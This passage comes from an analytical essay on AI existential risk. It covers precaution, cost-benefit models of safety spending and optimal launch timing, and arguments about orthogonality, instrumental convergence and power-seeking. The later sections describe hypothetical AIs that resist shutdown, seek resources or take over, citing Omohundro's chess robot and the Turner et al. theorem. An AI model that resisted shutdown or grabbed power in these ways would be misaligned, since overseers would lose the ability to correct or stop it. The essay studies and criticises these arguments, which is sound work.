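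The argument that we should build AI because it may cure diseases has the same weakness as the argument about seawater. The cures might come from AI systems with little autonomy, or from research that does not use AI. The hope of a cure is therefore a reason to support medical research, but showing that this research needs highly autonomous AI requires a further argument.

Hansson gives three signs that a possibility is serious: its effect would be novel, it would have no limit in space or time, and it would interfere with complex systems that are in balance. Loss of control over AI has all three. Nobody has experience of it, software can spread around the world, the loss might be permanent, and it could affect power grids, financial markets and governments. An AI agent that books the wrong flight has none of them. These signs help to decide which possibilities to study first, but they don't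 show how likely a possibility is, since polywater had all three and turned out not to exist.

In **hypothetical retrospection**, the decision-maker imagines looking back on a decision from several different futures and asks whether it is still defensible, given what people knew when they made it. A decision can pass this test even if it turns out badly.

| Decision | If the AI would have escaped control | If the AI would have stayed under control |
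|---|---|---|
| Build it without safeguards | A catastrophe that people had been warned about | The benefits come soonest |
| Never build it | No catastrophe | People die of diseases that it would have cured |
| Study how to control it, and decide later whether to build | A better chance of avoiding the catastrophe | Some money lost, and perhaps some time |

Developers who had ignored the warnings would find it very hard to excuse the catastrophe in the first row. A government that had permanently banned the technology because of what it "may" do would struggle to justify the ban to the families in the second row. The third decision is the easiest to defend in both futures. Someone who thought catastrophe likely could still defend a ban, even to those families, but the defence would depend on that likelihood.

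### Why a smaller conclusion does better

Suppose we keep the premise that AI may escape human control, but conclude only that some people should research how to prevent it. The hope of cures is no longer an objection, because society can fund both kinds of research. The possibility that another developer will build the system anyway now strengthens the argument, since published methods for controlling AI could help whoever builds it. Little is wasted if the danger turns out not to be real.

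Research on making AI systems obey could also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, either by making the systems more useful and so speeding up their development, or by giving developers false confidence. These worries are specific enough to take seriously, but they are better reasons to choose the research carefully than to do none. Some of it, such as looking for ways existing agents evade their instructions, is less likely to have these effects.

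An argument from mere possibility can fail even if it asks only for research. It was reasonable for a few chemists to look into polywater, but anyone can make up another chemical that might destroy the world, and there aren't enough chemists to investigate them all. The case for research on loss of control is stronger because of the evidence from the second step of the procedure. But it supports only "some" research, which could mean two people or twenty thousand.

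### The precautionary principle

Governments have their own rule for acting before the evidence is complete, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it rules out an excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

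Under a Rio rule for AI, a company could not refuse inexpensive safety tests by arguing that nobody had proved its model dangerous. A Wingspread rule would require the company to show that the model was safe.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak versions but argues that a strong version, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep useful drugs from patients who need them, so the strong version rules out both requiring the trials and skipping them.

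Even the cost of a regulation can endanger health. American officials proposed reducing the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause over 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. By some estimates, one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. At that rate, the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for these estimates, but someone who wants to guard against every possible harm can't ignore them.

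Applied to AI, the strong precautionary principle would forbid building the system, because people might lose control of it, and would also forbid not building it, because patients might die without it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a new danger worries them more than a treatment they never receive.

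Defenders reply that Sunstein criticizes a version of the precautionary principle that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the version used to recommend a precaution must not also condemn it. These limits avoid paralysis when only one of the choices carries a severe threat. They help less with AI, because people fear catastrophe both from building the technology and from lacking it.

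Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends placing the burden of proof on firms because it gives them a reason to investigate the dangers of their products. That is attractive for AI, since developers have better access to their models than anyone else. But if Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban on such models until somebody found out how.

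The weak version is less trivial than it sounds. Steel argues that officials have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to delay, and that these delays caused serious and lasting harm. Asbestos is the standard example. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that many had involved no regulation and that others were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This record supports acting early with modest measures. It has little bearing on a long worldwide halt to a major technology, which would be neither modest nor easy to arrange.

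### Cautious rules that disagree

Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule that works without probabilities. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances.

The encyclopedia gives Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the chemical will save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

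| Option | Chemical works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Two cautious decision rules lead to different choices here. Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because its largest possible regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

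The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only under four conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, those outcomes are realistic, and the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI. A healthy person content with life as it is might meet it, but someone with an incurable disease would not.

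### What precaution may cost

*Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the idea that the more damage a risk could do, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. But taking a risk seriously could mean anything from reading a report to rebuilding an economy.

In the 2020 encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, Munthe asks how far precaution should go and argues that carelessness and precaution both have moral drawbacks. The drawbacks of precaution include its direct costs, any new risks it creates and the benefits it delays. For example, farmers who wait for safety studies of a new crop may have to keep spraying pesticides that the crop would have made unnecessary.

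For most dangers, further study eventually stops being worthwhile. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, worries that this never happens with existential risks. If everything is at stake, spending a little more to understand the danger always seems worthwhile, until no money is left for clean water or hospitals. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to practise a religion, and asks why people who are moved by existential risk don't also practise one.

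Olle Häggström answered that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager does not favour any one of them. This applies the test of alternative effects to theology. Munthe replies that people can imagine just as many ways for humanity to end, and money spent on one is unavailable for the rest. Häggström also argued that there was better evidence for the existential risks, to which Munthe objects that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary. Munthe seems to reject this argument too quickly. The exact standard may be arbitrary, but there is some evidence for loss of control, whereas there was soon none for polywater. His point about spending is stronger, because evidence that a danger deserves attention does not show when we have spent enough on it.

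Munthe suggests two ways to set a limit. One is to identify an option that is *good enough*. Ten options for a new technology might range from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of study in between. If the sixth is good enough, choosing an earlier one is irresponsible, and every step beyond the sixth is harder to justify. Where the limit falls depends on what people already have. If there is no treatment for a serious illness, doctors should not delay a promising new one for long, but they can be more cautious when a decent treatment exists. Munthe admits he has not worked out what makes an option good enough in general.

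The other way, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when a precaution will end. People are reluctant to start costly projects with no clear end, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to continue. Setting an end point helps with both problems, even if the point is somewhat arbitrary.

Hansson gives a good and a bad example of precaution. Biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA in July 1974, studied the danger and resumed them with safeguards after the Asilomar conference in February 1975. In the early 1980s, countries around the world banned men who have sex with men from ever donating blood, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020. A pause in AI development could likewise outlast its purpose if nobody had settled how it would end. Setting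 an end date might not be enough, because the date could arrive before researchers had learned whether the system was safe.

### Where a probability becomes necessary

A mere possibility can be a sufficient reason to act when we lose almost nothing by acting and no comparable possibility gives us a reason not to, as in the pistol example. A possibility supported by some specific evidence can also justify a limited effort to learn more. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers cannot always wait for probabilities.

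Keeping options open has extra value when one choice is irreversible and people expect to know more soon. Economists call this option value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest, which people can cut down later but can hardly restore. Building a system that nobody could switch off would also be irreversible. But waiting can be irreversible too, for example if a patient dies during the delay.

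When a precaution means giving up something of great value, we need at least a rough idea of the probabilities. Suppose that a pause in AI development would lead to the deaths of 8 million people whom AI would have cured. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the pause prevents more deaths on average than it causes only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one in a thousand. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence covers trade-offs of this kind in detail. Legislators voting on such a pause need some reason to think that the reduction is larger or smaller than one in a thousand, though they don't need an exact figure.

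## What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Governments already put a price on small chances of death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how American officials set it by studying what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, and how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. We can use it to estimate what avoiding a small chance of catastrophe is worth to people now alive, without counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

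In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison suggests that people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

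### Deriving the rule

People should not necessarily spend as much on prevention as they would pay to eliminate a risk, because prevention may not work. Jones looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar would bring one dollar of benefit.

Suppose that society spends *x* on prevention and consumes *c*. The chance of extinction is *δ*, and the rest of an average person's life is worth *V*. Let *η* stand for effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Raising spending by 1 per cent then costs 0.01*x*. It lowers the risk by 0.01 × *η* × *δ*, which is worth 0.01 × *η* × *δ* × *V*. At the best level of spending the cost and the benefit are equal, and dividing both by 0.01*c* gives

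*x*/*c* = *η* × *δ* × *V*/*c*.

Spending relative to consumption should therefore equal effectiveness times risk times the value of life, with that value measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, which he thinks is pessimistic. The result is

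0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In the full model, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's baseline is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. No amount of money can remove more than half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this baseline. He finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the best spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but money can remove at most a fifth of it, the best spending is 5.9 per cent.

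Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, could be anything from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities that spending is worthwhile.

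### When the best spending is nothing

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model this happens if the risk is low enough, even though the catastrophe would kill everyone.

To find the threshold, we need the value of the life that people would still have ahead of them after ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would by then have 30, which reduces 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting by 1 per cent a year reduces it further to about 122, which Jones rounds to 120. By his approximation, some spending is worthwhile only if

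0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × *δ* × 120 > 1.

The first 0.5 is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the 10 is the number of years, and the second 0.5 is the share of the risk that money can remove at all. The left side comes to 300*δ*, so the threshold is one in 300, or 0.33 per cent.

This approximation understates how much the first dollar achieves. The exact condition replaces 0.5 × 10 with 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, and 120 with 122. The left side is then about 423*δ*, and the threshold falls to 0.24 per cent. Showing that AI could cause extinction does not establish whether the risk is above or below this threshold. Effectiveness matters just as much. With a 1 per cent risk, optimal spending in Jones's model is still zero if money is only a fifth as effective as he assumes.

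Jones's figures probably make spending look better than it is, because they are inconsistent. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP in the baseline case reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. If the potential loss is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth 0.3 years of consumption, less than a third of its cost. Even the first dollar returns only about 42 cents. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

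The apparent cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the cost of protecting it. If both are in the same units, the threshold rises from 0.24 to about 2.4 per cent, and the best response to a 1 per cent risk is to spend nothing. Optimal spending is then 8.3 per cent of GDP for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. The lower bound needs the same correction. It is 1.8 per cent of a single year's consumption, or 0.18 per cent a year for ten years.

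The rule itself is sound, but Jones had to guess how much safety a year's GDP would buy. His curve implies that the first few billion dollars are not much more effective per dollar than the next few hundred billion. If a few inexpensive measures work far better than that, they could be worthwhile even when the risk is well below 1 per cent.

### Starting from a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley start with specific measures, which avoids the guess about a year's GDP. Their list for the American government includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect all of this to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5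 billion people.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years, a high rate that makes prevention look less valuable, leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures are therefore worth their cost even if we count only the benefit to them.

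The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest number, and it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Given their other assumptions, the measures would break even at about 0.06 points, so the estimate has little room for error. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, however.

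Only a small part of the total, at most $10 billion, would go to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go on preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that pandemics on the scale of Covid-19 are enough to justify that spending. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That reduction would be easy to achieve if the risk is several per cent and the research helps at all, but harder if the risk is tiny or the research speeds up dangerous systems as much as it helps control them.

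Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of arguments about the distant future. They describe the usual longtermist argument as based on the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. Many voters reject this premise, and a government that accepted it would have to bear extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments would spend little more than citizens are willing to pay, and Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy.

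### What growth is worth

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks what to spend on safety, as do Shulman and Thornley. A society could also decline to build it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year while people remain in charge. An AI takeover could raise that to 30 per cent a year if the AI's goals match humanity's, but it kills everyone at once if they do not. The planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, so well-being a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as well-being today. The calculation includes people not yet born, but this discount rate puts most of the weight on the next few decades.

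The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so rapid growth that never ends is worth a large risk. Above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so people who are already comfortable gain little from even enormous increases in wealth and would lose everything by dying. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, which gives their ceiling of 0.28 per cent. Jones reports a similar pattern from his 2024 model, in which AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. The acceptable risk is 33 per cent when risk aversion is 1 and no more than 2 per cent when it is 2 or 3.

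Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk of extinction if nobody could stop AI. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and, if people survive that, a 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove both risks.

This figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, so it is not a recommended budget. A patient might pay $50,000 for a guaranteed cure, but that doesn't justify spending as much on a drug that may not work. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety, but that follows only if there are enough useful projects to spend the extra money on.

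### The case for accepting a high risk

In Growiec and Prettner's model, people become richer but don't live longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what longer lives would be worth. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. Without some medical breakthrough, all of these people will die, and about 170,000 die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

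He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence under human control would cure ageing, so everyone's chance of dying in a given year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

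(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97 per cent.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table keeps Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching, but changes what people can expect and how much they discount the future. The discounted rows use constant death rates, as Bostrom's later models do.

| If the launch goes well | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
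|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | None | 97% |
| 60 years of life | None | 33% |
| 1,400 years of life | 3% | 44% |
| One in ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 3% | 7% |

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But no treatment yet stops people from ageing, so the figure is speculative, though there are some reasons to hope for it. Anyone who asks campaigners to defend their probability of catastrophe should also ask Bostrom how likely a cure for ageing is.

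Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his model, one person in 40 dies each year during the wait. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the chance of success is 80 per cent, and each year of delay forfeits roughly a fortieth of that, or 2 percentage points. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 2 points. For most of the cases he tries, the best delay is less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

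Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also finds that developers should launch sooner if the system passes safety tests and later if it fails them. This resembles a conditional commitment, but it also commits developers to go ahead when the results are good.

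The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the 8 billion now alive. Bostrom's constant rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, is about three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over a lifetime, although most people die in old age. At the actual rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20 per cent risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

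The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He thinks that putting them off to a later paper lets Bostrom present reckless recommendations as mere calculations. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and would not answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom allows for such caution in some of his models and finds that it lengthens the best delays only somewhat.

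Häggström's strongest point is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but his analysis shows why it matters. An early launch would benefit people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, while the young and comfortable would do better to wait. A gain in average life expectancy doesn't justify imposing the risk on a healthy 20-year-old who never agreed to it. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

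### Why the answers differ

| Work | Decision | What people gain if AI goes well | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | How much to spend on safety | Not counted | 15.8% of GDP for a 1% risk, or for a 10% risk after correcting the units |
| Shulman and Thornley | Whether to fund a list of measures | Not counted | Benefits of $646 billion for $400 billion |
| Growiec and Prettner | Whether to develop the technology | Growth of 30% a year | Accept a risk of up to 0.28% |
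| Bostrom | Launch now or never | 1,400 years of life | Accept a risk of up to 97% |

The gap between 0.28 and 97 per cent arises mostly because a rich person has little use for more goods but plenty of use for more years in which to enjoy them. In Jones's 2024 model, people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of no more than 2 per cent for faster growth alone, but about 25 per cent if AI also halved death rates. Someone who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI, so only the total risk of death matters to them.

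Bostrom's argument supports launching sooner than many people would like, but it also strengthens the case for spending on safety. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. If people would have only 40 years left even with success, the same reduction adds less than five months. Under Jones's rule, a longer and better future raises the value of life, which justifies spending more on safety. Launching sooner conflicts with improving safety only when the safety work requires delay.

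Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety as a separate purchase. Reducing the risk can then delay growth and cures, and Jones's calculation leaves out those losses.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one version of this choice. A laboratory that wants more computing power for safety research has to take it from its customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers makes their services worse but delays nothing, while taking it from research slows everything down. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent at full speed, it falls to 14 per cent if customers give up services worth about two months of normal use and most of the safety work comes early.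 Gan assumes how quickly safety research reduces danger, so the scenario doesn't show that the research would work this well.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questions whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small, separate risks, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent everyone from dying together. These models also assume that the probability of catastrophe is known. Lashkari suggests judging each option by the least favourable probability in a plausible range, which would favour more spending on safety and make Bostrom's gamble less attractive.

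### Several catastrophes at once

All of these calculations become less reliable when society faces several large dangers. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whom Jones cites, argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that preventing every catastrophe may be a mistake even if preventing each one would be worth its cost when considered alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that people face ten dangers. They would give up 15 per cent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 12 per cent. Each project passes the test alone, but all ten together cost 120 per cent of consumption. Long before the money ran out, people would be so much poorer that giving up another 12 per cent would hurt far more than giving up the first. They therefore have to compare combinations of projects, because judging each project separately would approve all ten, which they could not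 afford.

Preventing one danger can also make it more worthwhile to prevent another. Suppose that AI and an engineered pandemic each have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, independently of each other. The chance of surviving both is 25 per cent. Removing one danger raises it to 50 per cent, a gain of 25 points, and then removing the other raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 50. The second gain is larger because the people saved no longer face the first danger. If each danger has only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, this effect almost disappears.

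Bostrom finds the same connection between AI and ordinary mortality. If medical researchers learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safe launch, because fewer of them would die in the meantime.

These interactions matter more for larger proposals. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about 0.14 per cent of American GDP a year, which is small enough that officials could judge them without first deciding how to handle every other danger. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI alone would leave much less for pandemics and nuclear war.

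## Whether greater autonomy sharpens conflicts between goals

The cost-benefit models start from a probability that AI kills everyone. That probability could be several per cent or close to zero, depending partly on what a capable system would do when its goals differed from those of the people around it.

Differences between an AI system's goals and what people want are mostly nuisances at present, because the systems can do little to act on them. An assistant that slightly prefers long answers wastes a few minutes of a reader's time. A more capable system would have more ways to act on these differences, and greater autonomy would leave fewer people able to notice and correct them. But a more capable system might also better understand what people want, which could reduce the conflict. The argument that conflict would grow combines a claim about which goals an intelligent system could have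 with a claim about what it would need to achieve them.

### Can a brilliant system have a foolish goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on any system clever enough to be dangerous to also be wise enough to behave well. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

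Bales and colleagues explain that Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at finding the best means to an end. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis in that sense. But they argue that AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They also argue that a system with this ability might not keep a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Bales and colleagues are unconvinced, because some people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

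The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but bad goals might still be rare. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has pointed out that developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain the goals of real systems. Safety depends on how those systems turn out, which we can't infer from the thesis.

### The same means for different ends

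Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any advanced system with a goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal. His talk on the subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, even if it had no fear of death, because it can't win games while it is off. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to seek them even if it weren't greedy.

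Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. One exception is an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which would have no use for power. Self-improvement may also be an exception. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and so might prefer to stay as it is.

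Where the claim holds, agents can come into conflict without hostility, as when an AI system and the people around it want the same electricity. The more the system could achieve with extra electricity, the more it has to gain by taking some of theirs.

Proponents often add that even a small difference in goals could be disastrous. Bales and colleagues compare a highly capable system whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours to a genie that grants wishes too literally. Whether this is right depends on how the goals differ. Suppose that people value a unit of clean air as much as a unit of factory output, while the AI system that runs the factories values air at nine-tenths of that. It would give up 100 units of air for 95 units of output, which people would refuse. But however often it repeats this trade, people lose at most a tenth of the value of the air. A system that placed no value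 on air would give up all of it for any gain in output.

This calculation assumes that every unit of air is worth the same, but the last breathable air is worth far more than the first. A system that missed this could kill everyone through a seemingly small error. The same error might never matter in a system that controlled one factory, because that system could not use up enough air. In this case, at least, greater capability makes the same difference in goals more dangerous.

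### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves something similar mathematically. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. The paper measures the agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged across many different goals.

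A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can either accept shutdown, a state it can never leave, or stay on and then settle permanently in a library or a garden. Its designers assign 3 points to one of these three final states, 2 to another and 1 to the last, which they can do in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 points in two of them, and in the other four the agent scores higher by staying on.

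This is because staying on leads to more places where the highest reward might be. If each state's reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of the library and the garden is worth 2/3. The agent therefore has more power, by the researchers' measure, if it stays on.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version, which compares two choices. The first opens up everything the second does, apart from the names of the states, and perhaps more. If any set of rewards is reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the assignments favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves the fewest options, so for most assignments a perfect planner that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while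 staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened the result. In the original paper's small example, at least three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown, whereas the first proof guaranteed only half.

The theorem is about how many reward assignments have a certain property, and a developer trains a system with only one of them. Turner and colleagues noted that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice. Their proof also assumes perfect planning, which real systems rarely achieve in complicated settings, though the researchers expected the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They wrote that nobody yet formally understood if, when or why seeking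 power in their sense tends to take power away from others.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, who also built the model of existential risk over many centuries, thinks that this unproved step is where the argument fails. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
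- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but he doubts that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to pursue a means to one of them if that would sacrifice the others. Arguments that agents will pursue power also tend to assume that AI systems will single-mindedly maximise something, which may not be true.

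The third claim requires much more than the second. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people go as far as robbing a bank, and very few try to rule the world. He thinks the prospect itself puts most people off, as well as the poor chance of success. Anyone who argues that AI systems would be different has to explain why those systems would care so little about the consequences.

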